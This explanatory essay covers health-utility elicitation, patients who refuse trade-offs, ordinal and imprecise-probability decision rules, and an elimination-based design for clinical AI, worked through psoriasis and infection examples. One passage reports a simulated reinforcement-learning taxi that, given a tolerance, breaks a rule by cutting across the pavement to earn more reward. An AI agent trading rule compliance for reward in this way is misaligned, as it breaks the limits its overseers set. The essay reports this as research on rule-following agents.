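The standard gamble applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern method. The respondent chooses between living in some health state for certain and a gamble between full health and death, and the interviewer varies the odds until the two options seem equally good to the respondent.

The time trade-off asks people to give up years of life rather than accept a risk. In *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a study of a blistering skin disease, members of the British public chose between 10 years in a described state and a shorter life in full health. The value of the state was the number of healthy years they found equally good, divided by 10. Someone who considers 7 healthy years as good as 10 in the described state gives that state a value of 0.7.

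The time trade-off and the standard gamble each add an assumption. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* notes that the time trade-off requires the value of a state not to depend on how long it lasts. This assumption fails for a state that is bearable for a month but unbearable for ten years. Ten years is the most common period used in the time trade-off, according to *The time horizon matters*, but the period varies between studies. The standard gamble assumes that people follow the axioms of expected utility when they face risk, and many do not. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from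 both options, so under the independence axiom anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 should also prefer the 34% chance of $2,400. One option in the standard gamble is always certain, so a particular preference for certainty would raise the values it produces.

Its values are higher than those from a visual analogue scale, on which respondents mark how good a state is. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, patients valued seven possible health states and their own, and the visual scale gave a lower average for every one. *Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy* found the same in every scenario. That paper attributes the gap to risk aversion and to people overestimating small probabilities, but still considers the two methods comparable for making decisions. Treating them as comparable is safe only if the value at which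 the decision changes does not lie between their results. For the patient with the cane, the advice reverses if the two methods give values on opposite sides of 0.6.

People also disagree with their own answers. Yiu, Al-Janabi and colleagues (2022), in *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods*, asked 14 people to think aloud while valuing states of mental well-being. When the software showed the ranking implied by each person's time trade-offs, nine disagreed with part of it. Five had been confused about which option to click, so some of the mismatch comes from the procedure. But if values put states in the wrong order, they can't be relied on to measure how much better one state is than another.

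The numbers people assign to health outcomes can also change with their circumstances. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, cite an experiment in which the price people would pay for pain relief depended strongly on how much money they had available.

### Patients who will not trade

Some people refuse the trades that the standard gamble and the time trade-off depend on. A man who accepts no risk of death to be rid of chronic pain will turn down every gamble, so the interviewer records a value of 1 for the pain. He also gives a mild rash a value of 1, so the scale doesn't show that he prefers the rash to the pain. The time trade-off has the same problem with anyone who will not give up any length of life.

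Meghani, Chittams and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain*, looked for lexicographic choices among 241 patients with cancer pain. Each patient made a series of choices between two treatments that differed in type of drug, pain relief, type and severity of side effects, and cost. The researchers counted a patient's set of choices as lexicographic if one attribute accounted for more than half of the total importance and the fitted model predicted the choices well. By that definition, 29% of the sets were lexicographic.

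This definition of lexicographic behavior is loose. An attribute with just over half the importance can outweigh all the others combined when it varies over its full range, which for pain relief was from under 50% to 100%. The same patient might still accept a drop from 100% to 90% relief for milder side effects, which a strict priority would forbid. The design also encouraged simple strategies, as Meghani and colleagues acknowledge, because there were only two options and the software made them differ on as many attributes as possible. The study reports that White patients behaved lexicographically more often than African-American patients. White patients accounted for 60% of the lexicographic sets and African-American patients for 40%, but White patients were also 58% of the sample.

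Yiu and colleagues found something similar: six of their 14 participants chose based only on the one or few aspects of well-being that mattered most to them. One man, for instance, explained a choice by citing just two of the seven aspects, being relaxed and having people close to him. This was a convenience sample, mainly of university staff and students, so the proportion is weak evidence of how common this is.

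Patients who refuse to trade may be expressing a real priority or taking a shortcut through a tiring questionnaire. Meghani and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not ask patients how they had decided. They suspect that real priorities played a part, since the patients were in pain and had good reason to take the questions seriously. Patients may also refuse because the study never offered enough in return. For example, a patient who ignores costs of up to $100 a month may well care about a monthly cost of $1,000.

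Three months after the first interview, 88% of the patients who had put most of their weight on pain relief still ranked it first or second. About 60% of the other patients also ranked it that high, so the 88% is weaker evidence of a stable priority than it first appears. Across all attributes, agreement between the two interviews was only fair, with a kappa of 0.28 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The group averages hardly changed, with pain relief accounting for 33% of importance in the first interview and 32% in the second. Weights from such a study may therefore describe a population well but be a poor guide to an individual patient's priorities.

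A better test would simplify the choice and then increase the benefit offered in exchange for less pain relief. If a patient who chose on pain relief alone begins to trade when she has only two attributes to compare, her earlier refusal was probably a shortcut. If she still refuses when the benefit offered is very large, and can explain why, a clinical system has good reason to treat pain relief as a priority.

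Preference studies probably understate how often people refuse to trade one health outcome for another. Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*, advise designers to leave out lexicographic attributes because respondents will accept no trade-offs on them. A study that follows this advice excludes the attributes on which respondents are most likely to have strict priorities.

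### Values with no common measure

Walasek and Brown argue that people refuse some trade-offs because they have several values and no common currency, such as happiness or utility, in which to compare them. Attributes that serve the same value can offset each other, so less nausea can make up for more fatigue if both matter only for comfort. But comfort and length of life may be different values, and then there is no rate at which to exchange them. On this account, people use non-compensatory rules because they have no alternative, and saving effort is at most a minor reason.

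Walasek and Brown's evidence is indirect. Inconsistent prices for pain relief could arise because money and pain have no common measure, or because people have one but apply it inaccurately. Walasek and Brown admit that it is hard to prove that something does not exist. They also restrict their argument to everyday choices, such as cameras, apartments and jobs, and exclude gambles. Almost every treatment decision is a gamble, so applying the theory to medicine extends it beyond its stated scope.

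Even if values such as length of life and comfort have no common measure, it doesn't follow that a clinical system should use a priority order. Walasek and Brown note that ranking values is itself a comparison between them. The lack of a common measure doesn't determine whether length of life comes before comfort, so the order has to come from somewhere else, such as the patient's decision or a professional rule.

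### The case for numbers

The classic defence of utilities, that people without them can be exploited, is a good argument for transitive preferences but not for a numerical scale. A patient who prefers drug A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the drug she started with. A strict priority order is transitive, so a patient who follows one can't be exploited this way. Transitivity, completeness and independence together give only the ranked list of utilities that Blume and colleagues describe. Reducing that list to one number also requires continuity.

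The usual argument for continuity is that people who say they would never risk death for $10 will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Philosophers still disagree about whether this argument is decisive and how to treat tiny risks under strict priorities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if preferences are just what people choose, they are complete whenever a choice is unavoidable. This makes completeness easier to defend in a hospital, where clinicians must either treat or not, than in a theoretical discussion. A hospital that gives anticoagulants at a 15% risk of a clot and withholds them at 5% has acted as if a missed clot were between 5.7 and 19 times as bad as needless treatment, even if no one has discussed the ratio. Declining to state the trade-off leaves it in place and makes it harder to criticise. But the implied ratio only describes what the hospital does.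 It doesn't measure what patients want, and the hospital's other policies may imply a different ratio.

The most practical defence of a numerical scale is that a rough number is often enough. If the patient with the cane is sure she would refuse an operation with a 70% chance of success, the cane is worth more than 0.7 to her, and she should refuse one with 60% as well. Sengupta and Panda make the same point with intervals. If a patient's risk is between 20% and 30% and her treatment threshold is between 5% and 15%, the ranges do not overlap, so the advice to treat is clear.

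It would be simpler still to ask her about the 60% operation directly, since one decision between two options does not require a utility scale. A scale becomes useful when a system must predict from a few answers what the patient would say about many other options, but errors in the scale then affect all of those predictions.

### What order alone can deliver

An ordinal ranking of outcomes, combined with their probabilities, is enough to settle some choices. Suppose a second operation offers the same 60% chance of walking unaided, but a 30% chance of the cane and a 10% chance of the wheelchair. It is better than the first operation however much the patient values the cane, as long as the cane ranks between the other two outcomes. But whether it is better than keeping the cane for certain depends on that value, so the patient's original difficulty remains.

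Qualitative decision theory tries to go further without any measured quantities. In the possibilistic version, each outcome has a utility u and a plausibility π on the same ordered scale from 0 to 1, where π = 1 means fully plausible and π = 0 impossible. An action then has two values:

Pessimistic value = the lowest, over all outcomes, of max(1 − π, u)

Optimistic value = the highest, over all outcomes, of min(π, u)

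The pessimistic value is low only if some outcome is both bad and plausible. The formulas take maximums and minimums and never average values, so the numbers serve as ranks.

If the operation's outcomes are walking unaided, with π = 1, and a wheelchair, with π = 0.9, its pessimistic value is 0.1 and its optimistic value is 1. Whether the cane's utility is 0.5 or 0.8, the patient keeps the cane if she uses the pessimistic value and has the operation if she uses the optimistic one. The cane's exact utility no longer affects her decision, which now depends on which of the two values she uses.

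The old problem can also recur. If the wheelchair is much less plausible, with π = 0.3, the pessimistic value of the operation rises to 0.7. The patient should then have the operation if the cane's value is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8. To apply the rule, she has to judge whether the cane is higher on the scale of value than the wheelchair is on the scale of implausibility, which is hardly easier than answering a question about a gamble.

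The method can also give the same score to options that are not equally good, which *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2016) calls the drowning effect. In a simplified version of the paper's example, two drugs normally lead to an outcome with utility 0.5. Each also has a rare outcome with π = 0.2, which has utility 0.3 for the first drug and 0.5 for the second. The second drug is never worse and sometimes better, yet both drugs score 0.5 on both formulas because the normal outcome alone determines the score.

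The remedy is a lexicographic rule, which compares the worst entries first and, if they tie, then the next worst, and so on. Here the normal outcomes tie and the rare ones favour the second drug. Ben Amor and colleagues extend this to sequences of decisions, where combining the steps into a single plausibility would bring back the drowning effect. Their refined rules compare strategies path by path, rank all of them, and never tie a strategy with one that clearly improves on it. The rules can be computed in reasonable time.

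The refined rules are also equivalent to expected utility with infinitesimal probabilities and utilities, where each level is vastly larger than the next. The weights 121, 11 and 1 make a sum behave like a priority order in the same way. An ordinal rule that always reaches a decision is therefore, in effect, using some very extreme numbers. A related model by Lehmann also uses infinitely small and large values. It relaxes both continuity and independence, and includes the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case.

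A purely ordinal approach can also drop the common scale for value and plausibility. The natural rule is to prefer one drug to another if it is more likely to turn out better. Suppose a disease has three equally likely subtypes. In the first, drug A works best, then B, then C. In the second the order is B, C, A, and in the third it is C, A, B. A does better than B in two of the three subtypes, as does B than C, and C than A. The rule therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that can also arise in majority voting.

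One way to avoid such circles is to let a more plausible subtype outweigh all the less plausible ones together. The rule then makes no recommendation when the subtypes are equally plausible. If the first subtype becomes slightly more plausible than the other two, the rule recommends A, even if A is useless in both of them. Such a rule is therefore indecisive or overconfident in the cases where probabilities would help most.

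### When a cardinal scale is warranted

A system does not need a cardinal scale if only two outcomes are possible, or if one action is better under every assignment of values consistent with the patient's ranking of outcomes. In all other cases, it needs some information about how much better the patient considers one outcome than another, and the scale is warranted only if its numbers contain some of that information.

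Assigning numbers to severity grades does not justify a numerical utility scale. A system that codes mild, moderate and severe pain as 1, 2 and 3 and averages them has invented the distances between the grades. Values from a standard gamble or time trade-off are better, provided the patient was willing to trade and agrees with the ranking her answers imply. A further check is to use those values to predict her choice between two options she has not yet seen, and then ask her. If another elicitation method would change her value enough to change the advice, the system should not present its recommendation as following from her preferences.

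Population averages are warranted as a guide to a policy that must treat everyone alike, as long as those who adopt it accept the convention that full health counts equally for each person. These averages do not justify overruling an individual whose own answers conflict with them.

When the numbers fail these tests, that does not by itself justify a priority order, which requires a stronger assumption about the patient's preferences than any of the numbers it replaces. A patient who cannot say whether living with a cane is worth 0.5 or 0.8 has not said that avoiding a wheelchair matters more than everything else. A system can conclude only that her value lies somewhere in that range, so it has to ask her about this operation.

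## How would a clinical AI choose by elimination, step by step?

Sengupta and Panda propose a design in which the system first removes every action it can rule out, so any question it then asks the patient concerns only the few that remain. Their perspective paper describes the design and works through one case but reports no experiment.

The design separates estimating from choosing. A statistical model, as complex as its developers like, turns records, test results and images into beliefs about the patient's condition. These can be ranges instead of single probabilities, for example the spread of answers from several models. The system also keeps a range of values the patient might plausibly hold. A separate decision stage then works through six steps:

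1. List the possible actions and the outcomes that matter.
2. Apply hard constraints, which remove actions that are contraindicated, unsafe or infeasible.
3. Remove any action that another one beats under every plausible belief and every plausible set of values.
4. Treat actions as tied if they differ by less than a tolerance ε.
5. If several actions remain, order a test, ask the patient, or return them all.
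6. Break remaining ties with numbers, but only for outcomes with a sound scale, such as deaths or major bleeds, or after measuring the patient's values.

Once a step has removed an action, no later step can bring it back, even if the removal was a mistake. If a record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, the system will rule out penicillin and never compare it with other treatments.

### Five drugs in a weighted sum

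Sengupta and Panda discuss a patient with severe psoriasis, a history of alcoholism, poor adherence to treatment and a low income. The options are a biologic (a protein-based drug that targets a specific part of the immune system), methotrexate, ciclosporin, acitretin and apremilast. The paper gives no scores, so the ones below are invented. They run from 0 to 10, and higher is better for this patient.

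| | Efficacy | Safety | Affordability | Convenience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologic | 10 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 26 |
| Methotrexate | 5 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 25 |
| Ciclosporin | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| Acitretin | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 20 |
| Apremilast | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 24 |

With equal weights, the biologic has the highest total, although the patient can't afford it. If we correct for this by raising the weight on affordability above 1.1 and keeping the others at 1, methotrexate does instead, but it is the drug most dangerous to this patient's liver.

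Raising the weights of affordability and safety to 1.5 puts apremilast first, with 31 points against 30.5 for both the biologic and methotrexate. So a developer can tune the sum to avoid both mistakes. But the lead is only half a point, so a small error in one score would reverse it.

### The same drugs through the filter

The elimination rule first removes the biologic because the patient can't afford it. It then sorts the remaining drugs into low, moderate and high risk for this patient, and removes any drug in a higher class than another remaining drug. Sengupta and Panda put methotrexate in the high class and ciclosporin in the moderate one, so methotrexate is removed, however cheap and convenient it is. They give ciclosporin, acitretin and apremilast as examples of drugs that might remain for the later steps.

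As written, the filter keeps only drugs in the lowest risk class present, so those three can survive together only if they share a class. The European Dermatology Forum's *EuroGuiDerm Guideline for the Treatment of Psoriasis Vulgaris. Systemic Treatment* (2023) suggests that they don't. It lists alcoholism as an absolute contraindication to acitretin and alcohol abuse as one to methotrexate, so acitretin belongs in the high class. Apremilast probably belongs in the low class, because the guideline recommends laboratory tests during treatment only when the patient's history or examination gives a reason. Ciclosporin requires blood tests at weeks 4, 8, 12 and 16, then every four to eight weeks.

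If apremilast is the only low-risk drug, the AI eliminates ciclosporin too and chooses apremilast before comparing how well the drugs work. That comparison matters because apremilast is generally the weaker drug. *Balancing efficacy and hepatotoxicity*, a review of oral psoriasis drugs, reports that about 60–80% of patients on ciclosporin reach a 75% improvement in their psoriasis score within 12 weeks. The AI would choose even a drug that helped one patient in twenty if it were the only drug in the lowest risk class.

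The filter can also be too lenient. The paper's general template treats contraindications as hard constraints, but the psoriasis case puts them in the high-risk class. If methotrexate and acitretin were the only affordable drugs, both would go forward to tie-breaking because they are in the same risk class. A hard constraint would eliminate both, and the clinician would know to look for another option.

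A simple fix is to exclude the high-risk drugs and compare the low- and moderate-risk ones on other grounds. That leaves a choice between ciclosporin and apremilast. EDF lists impaired kidney function, poorly controlled blood pressure and severe liver disease among the absolute contraindications to ciclosporin, and the case gives no information on whether the patient has any of them. Doctors also usually avoid giving ciclosporin for psoriasis for more than two years. It requires regular blood tests, which are a particular problem for this patient because of their poor adherence, and neither step of the filter takes adherence into account. A sensible system would check for the contraindications and then ask whether the patient would accept regular blood tests for a better chance of clear skin.

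The list of actions needs checking too. EDF's *EuroGuiDerm Guideline for the Treatment of Psoriasis Vulgaris. Systemic Treatment* (2025) covers twelve biologics, which the case treats as a single action. It notes that biosimilars (near-copies of biologics that have lost patent protection) are often cheaper than the originals, so the patient might be able to afford one. It also covers fumarates and deucravacitinib, which the case leaves out.

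### Choosing with a range of probabilities

The psoriasis case uses fixed risk classes, so it doesn't show how to eliminate actions when the probabilities are uncertain. Suppose a patient is infected with either bacterium X or bacterium Y, and the model can only narrow the probability of X to between 30% and 70%. Drug A targets X, drug B targets Y, and drugs C and D work moderately well against both. The table gives the utility of each result on a scale from 0 to 100, followed by the expected utility at each end of the probability range. The last column gives the largest regret, which is the most utility a doctor could lose by giving that drug instead of the best one for the actual bacterium.

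| | If X | If Y | Expected utility at 30% | Expected utility at 70% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 100 | 20 | 44 | 76 | 40 |
| Drug B | 30 | 60 | 51 | 39 | 70 |
| Drug C | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 52 |
| Drug D | 50 | 40 | 43 | 47 | 50 |

Sengupta and Panda say that one action robustly dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for every plausible belief and set of values, and higher for at least one. Drug C robustly dominates D because C's expected utility of 48 is higher than D's anywhere in the range. The AI therefore eliminates D, even though D would be slightly better than C if the bacterium were certainly X. The AI only needs to check the two ends of the range, because expected utility changes linearly with the probability.

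Maximality keeps every action that no other action robustly dominates, here A, B and C. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares it with a cruder rule, interval dominance, which removes an action only if its whole range of expected utility lies below another's. A fifth drug whose results were always one point worse than A's would have a range of 43 to 75. This overlaps A's range of 44 to 76, so interval dominance would keep the drug. Maximality would remove it, because maximality compares the two drugs at the same probability each time.

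E-admissibility keeps only actions that are best for at least one plausible probability. Drug B is best when the probability of X is below about 36%, and A is best above that. C is never best, so this rule removes it and leaves A and B.

Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin) picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. The lowest values are 44 for A, 39 for B and 48 for C, so it picks drug C, which E-admissibility rejected. The same happens in Troffaes's example, a bet on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Of six options, interval dominance keeps five, maximality four and E-admissibility three, while Γ-maximin picks one that is not among those three.

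C guarantees 48 points, which is a reason to choose it when nobody knows whether A or B is better. But whatever the true probability of X, one of them has a higher expected utility than C. In this example, C scores 4 points more than A if the probability is 30% but 28 fewer if it is 70%, so a doctor would prefer C only if they cared about little besides the worst case.

Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is A. As Sengupta and Panda define it, the rule compares results for each bacterium separately and does not use the 30–70% range. It ranks D ahead of C, although C has the higher expected utility at every plausible probability. A system that uses regret to break ties should therefore remove dominated actions first, as their design does.

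### When to test and when to ask

If the probability of X is 50%, drug A leads the best alternative by 12 points. Across the whole range, its lead varies from −7 to 28. Sengupta and Panda would act at once only if the lead is reliably larger than ε, and otherwise look for information that could change the decision. Suppose a quick test narrows the range to 40–70%. A now scores at least 52 and no other drug scores more than 48, so A is the only drug left and the doctor can prescribe it.

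Troffaes points out that more precise beliefs can only shrink the sets that maximality and E-admissibility return. A wider range can enlarge them. If the model had no information about the bacterium and the range ran from 0% to 100%, C would no longer dominate D and maximality would keep all four drugs. Sengupta and Panda acknowledge that their rules become too cautious if developers make the ranges too broad. Γ-maximin would still return only C, with no indication of how little information the model had.

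Uncertainty about a patient's values works in the same way. Suppose drug C often causes diarrhoea, and its utility is 48 for a patient who minds this a lot and 54 for one who doesn't. With the original range of probabilities, A, B and C all remain. If the patient says she doesn't mind, the AI can eliminate B, which never scores above 51 and so is worse than C throughout the range. The choice between A and C still depends on which bacterium she has.

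### Which steps are truly ordinal?

Sengupta and Panda call dominance the ordinal core of their design, but they define it in two ways. The simpler definition compares actions on each outcome separately, such as death, bleeding and symptoms. One action dominates another if it is no worse on any outcome and better on at least one, so the comparison uses only the order of the values.

Robust dominance compares expected utilities, so it needs a cardinal scale. In the infection example, changing the utility of drug D against X from 50 to 59 does not change the order of the results in the table. But it raises D's expected utility at 70% to 53.3, and C no longer dominates D. Robust dominance would become ordinal if the range of plausible values included every scale that fits the patient's ranking. It would then remove far fewer actions, because a single unusual scale could keep an action from being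 dominated.

| Step | Uses only order? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Yes | A cutoff on one criterion |
| Risk-class filter | Yes | Ranked classes |
| Dominance on separate outcomes | Yes | A ranking of the actions on each outcome |
| Robust dominance, maximality, E-admissibility | No | Expected utilities |
| Tolerance | No | Meaningful differences on one criterion |
| Looking for information when the lead is small | No | Expected utilities |
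| Γ-maximin and minimax regret | No | Utilities with meaningful differences |

Sengupta and Panda would use regret sparingly because they accept that it needs more than a ranking. The same caution should apply to robust dominance, which comes much earlier in their design. A tolerance requires less than either. A difference of one percentage point in bleeding risk has to be meaningful, but no one has to be able to say how much efficacy would make up for it.

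The strictly ordinal version of dominance does little to protect patients. In the psoriasis table, no drug dominates any other. Methotrexate is the most affordable option, so no other drug is at least as good in every respect, and dominance can't eliminate it despite its danger to the liver. The biologic remains because it is the most effective. Only the hard constraints and the risk-class filter eliminate drugs in this case, and both depend on someone's decision about what counts as unacceptable.

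### Why near-ties need a tolerance

Two noisy estimates almost never tie exactly, so a strict lexicographic rule rarely reaches its second criterion. If the first criterion is bleeding risk, and a model estimates it at 2.01% for drug A and 2.02% for drug B, the rule selects drug A, even if A helps 40% of patients and B helps 90%.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, addresses the same problem in software agents that learn by trial and error to follow rules. An agent that has not finished learning might estimate the values of two equally good actions as 0.999 and 0.998, and a strict rule would discard the second. Alcaraz therefore keeps every action whose estimate is within a tolerance of the best and applies the next criterion to those.

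The tolerance also lets the system do slightly worse on the most important criterion. In one of Alcaraz's simulations, a taxi's first priority is to avoid breaking rules and its second is to earn rewards. The strict version obeyed the rules, but the version with a tolerance of one violation broke a rule once by cutting across the pavement to earn more.

Sengupta and Panda would base the tolerance ε on either the smallest difference that matters to patients or the uncertainty in the estimates. These can differ greatly. A difference of 0.8 percentage points in bleeding risk may be too small to measure reliably, but if it is real, it means 8 more bleeds per 1,000 patients. Better data should shrink a tolerance based on uncertainty but not change one based on what matters to patients.

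### How a tolerance makes choices run in a circle

Suppose three drugs have bleeding risks of 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.6% and help 50%, 60% and 70% of patients, respectively. The rule for comparing two drugs is to choose the more effective one if their bleeding risks are within 1 percentage point of each other, and the safer one otherwise.

| Comparison | Difference in risk | Decided by | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
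| 2.0% drug or 2.8% drug | 0.8 | Efficacy | 2.8% drug |
| 2.8% drug or 3.6% drug | 0.8 | Efficacy | 3.6% drug |
| 2.0% drug or 3.6% drug | 1.6 | Safety | 2.0% drug |

Each drug loses to one of the others, so the rule has no overall winner. If a program compares two drugs and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. The order in which a database lists the drugs would then determine the prescription.

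This happens because near-equality does not carry over from one pair to the next. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a theory of preference around this fact. The transitivity axiom applies to indifference as well as preference, and it fails whenever differences are too small to notice singly but noticeable when added together. This failure also complicates Sengupta and Panda's plan to collapse near-ties into equivalence classes. The 2.8% drug ties with both of the others, which don't tie with each other, so the three can't be sorted into classes of equals.

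*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes how a lexicographic rule that ignores small differences can produce circular preferences. Tversky noted that such a rule is especially appealing when the first criterion is noisy. For example, an employer might ignore differences of up to three IQ points between applicants and hire the more experienced one.

He also showed that people can behave this way. He selected eight Harvard students whose answers in a first session suggested that they might, and had them choose repeatedly between gambles. When the chances of winning were close, they mostly took the larger prize, and when the chances were far apart, most took the better chance. Six of the eight chose in circles, and the pattern was statistically significant for five of them. Later work suggests this is unusual. Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people show the circles predicted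 by one rule of this type. However, a program that applies the pairwise rule will produce the circle every time the numbers follow this pattern.

### Measuring from the best option

One solution is to measure the tolerance from the best remaining option instead of between pairs. Manzini and Mariotti study this procedure in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (2009), and Alcaraz uses it too. The lowest bleeding risk is 2.0%, so the rule keeps drugs with a risk of up to 3.0%. That removes the 3.6% drug. The 2.8% drug is the more effective of the two left, so the rule chooses it regardless of the order in which the drugs are compared.

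Now suppose the manufacturer withdraws the 2.0% drug, which the rule wasn't going to choose. The lowest risk becomes 2.8%, the limit rises to 3.8%, and the rule picks the 3.6% drug. Patients who would have received the 2.8% drug now get a riskier one, although neither drug has changed. In Manzini and Mariotti's own example, removing an option that nobody chose also changes the choice between the other two.

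Whichever of the three drugs a rule picks, one of the others beats it in a direct comparison. If the third drug is withdrawn, the choice switches to the drug that wins that comparison. Changing how the rule chooses among all three drugs can't prevent this as long as the pairwise choices stay the same.

Adding an option can change the result as much as removing one. If the list includes giving no drug, with a bleeding risk of 0.5%, the limit falls to 1.5% and all three drugs are eliminated. As in the psoriasis problem, one safe but weak option eliminates everything else. Alcaraz also suggests setting the tolerance as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst options, but then adding a very bad drug widens the tolerance and can change which good drug wins.

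Fixed limits avoid both circular preferences and choices that depend on which other drugs are available. If the rule accepts any drug with a bleeding risk of up to 3%, it rejects the 3.6% drug whatever else is available, and the 2.8% drug wins unless it is withdrawn. Fixed risk bands have the same advantage. The drawback is that any cutoff creates an abrupt boundary, and drugs with risks of 2.0% and 2.9% count as equal. This is probably still the better choice for a clinical system, because a committee can publish and defend a 3% limit but would struggle to explain why a patient's drug changed when a different one left the market.

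### Returning a set instead of one answer

When several actions survive and nothing justifies choosing between them, the system returns them all as an admissible set. Sengupta and Panda want the system to explain why it eliminated each of the other actions and what information or preference would narrow the choice further. For the psoriasis patient, the set would be ciclosporin and apremilast. The system would explain that the biologic is unaffordable, that alcoholism rules out methotrexate and acitretin, and that the choice between the remaining two depends on the patient's kidney function, blood pressure, liver health and willingness to have regular blood tests.

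Two actions can both be admissible for different reasons. If two drugs have nearly the same risks and benefits, the patient can take either. Drugs A and B in the infection example are also both admissible, but giving the wrong one would leave the patient 40 or 70 points worse off. The doctor needs a test to choose between them, and a message that either drug is acceptable would be dangerous. A clinical system should therefore show whether the options are nearly equal or whether there isn't yet enough information to tell which is better.

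A set of treatments also still needs a final rule for choosing among them. If the infected patient is too ill to wait for a test, someone has to choose among A, B and C. Γ-maximin selects C and minimax regret selects A, so the treatment can depend on which rule the design uses as its final tie-breaker.

Sengupta and Panda propose evaluating such sets by how often they include the best action and how many actions they contain. Both measures are necessary, because a system that always returned every drug would never miss the best one but would not narrow the choice.

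### Five predictions

Sengupta and Panda end with five predictions about how systems of this kind would compare with those that act on the highest score:

1. They improve net benefit mainly in close decisions, where the best action has only a small lead.
2. When medical practice and patient populations change over time, their decisions get worse by less than the predictions of score-based systems do.
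3. They lead to fewer low-value tests, and fewer follow-up procedures after incidental findings, without making care less safe.
4. Clinicians accept more of their advice, with no more alerts than before.
5. When the right choice depends on the patient's preferences, decisions improve because the patient sees the acceptable options and what separates them.

The first prediction is doubtful as it stands, because a wrong choice does the least harm when the options are nearly tied. Large gains are possible only if a lead that looks small is actually large, or if the score is biased. The second compares one system's decisions with another's predictions, but a fair test would judge both systems on their decisions. Sengupta and Panda suggest a suitable method, which is to build the systems on data from earlier years and compare their recommendations in later ones.

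The other three have a different problem. A score-based system could also hold back in close cases, order a test only when the result might change the decision, and show the patient two options. If an elimination system beat an ordinary scoring system on tests, alerts or patients' satisfaction, the improvement might come from those features rather than elimination. A convincing trial would give both systems the same predictive model and the same freedom to test, ask and return several options, so they differed only in the rule for removing actions.

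## Can a machine learn a priority rule from data?

People have had to supply the priority order, tolerances and cutoffs for the rules described so far. Machine learning could help by inferring a priority order from clinicians' past choices, searching for the best treatment policy under a given order, or learning a short rule for sorting patients. An inferred order describes existing practice. If a program finds that transplant centres put urgency first, whether they should do so is still a question about values.

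### Inferring priorities from choices

Suppose a program has thousands of pairs of treatment courses and a record of which course an expert preferred in each pair. The standard approach fits a single score, and the larger an option's lead in that score, the more likely the expert is predicted to prefer it. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) introduced a method called LORI that fits several scores ranked by priority, each with its own tolerance.

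On score rᵢ, the probability that option x is clearly better than option y is

Pr(x better on i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ[rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ]))

Here εᵢ is the tolerance and αᵢ measures how consistent the choices are. Swapping x and y gives the probability that x is clearly worse, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. The second score matters only after a tie on the first, so with two scores

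Pr(x preferred) = Pr(better on 1) + Pr(tie on 1) × Pr(better on 2)

In one of the paper's simulations, ε is 0.1 and α is about 22, so two options with equal scores tie 80% of the time and each is clearly better 10% of the time. An option that leads by 0.2 counts as clearly better 90% of the time. If two treatments are equal on the first score and x leads by 0.2 on the second, the expert prefers x 82% of the time (0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90).

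LORI fits the model by adjusting the scores and tolerances to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Most earlier methods for learning lexicographic preferences take a list of attributes, such as survival and side effects, and learn only their order. LORI also learns how to combine the raw data into each score. Because it includes tolerances, a fitted model can produce circular preferences, like the rule that compared three drugs by bleeding risk.

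LORI is early work, and its first test was a simulation of chemotherapy. Treatment shrinks the tumour but also lowers the white blood cell count. The simulated expert first tries to keep the average count at 5 or above, with no preference for higher values, and then tries to keep the tumour small. Hüyük and colleagues fitted LORI to 1,000 of the expert's choices and tested it on 1,000 more. It predicted 92.4% of them correctly, compared with 89.1% for T-REX, a method that fits a single score to the same choices.

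They then used each set of learned scores to train a treatment policy. The simulated clinicians followed the best policy half the time and acted at random otherwise. The expert's criteria favoured LORI's policy over the clinicians' in 71.5% of comparisons, T-REX's in 65.7%, and the best possible policy in 75.1%. LORI had an advantage because the expert's choices came from the same kind of model that it fits. When a single score generated the choices, LORI still did best, but by a smaller margin.

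The second test used real data on liver allocation in the United States. It covered 4,070 patients on the 2019 waiting list, 3,942 organs and about 2.45 million comparisons between the patient who got an organ and one who could have. The researchers estimated each patient's need, based on how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and the extra days of life the organ would provide. LORI and T-REX produced these scores:

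| | Weight on need | Weight on benefit | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX, single score | 0.0137 | 0.0086 | – |
| LORI, first score | 0.0139 | 0.0001 | 0.8944 |
| LORI, second score | 0.0002 | 0.0562 | 1.8830 |

Under T-REX, 1.6 extra days of benefit always make up for one day less of need. LORI's first score depends almost entirely on need, and a difference in need counts once it reaches about 64 days, which is the tolerance divided by the weight. On the second score, a difference in benefit counts once it reaches about 34 days. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that a difference in need of more than 65 days guarantees the organ to the needier patient, however much more the other patient would benefit.

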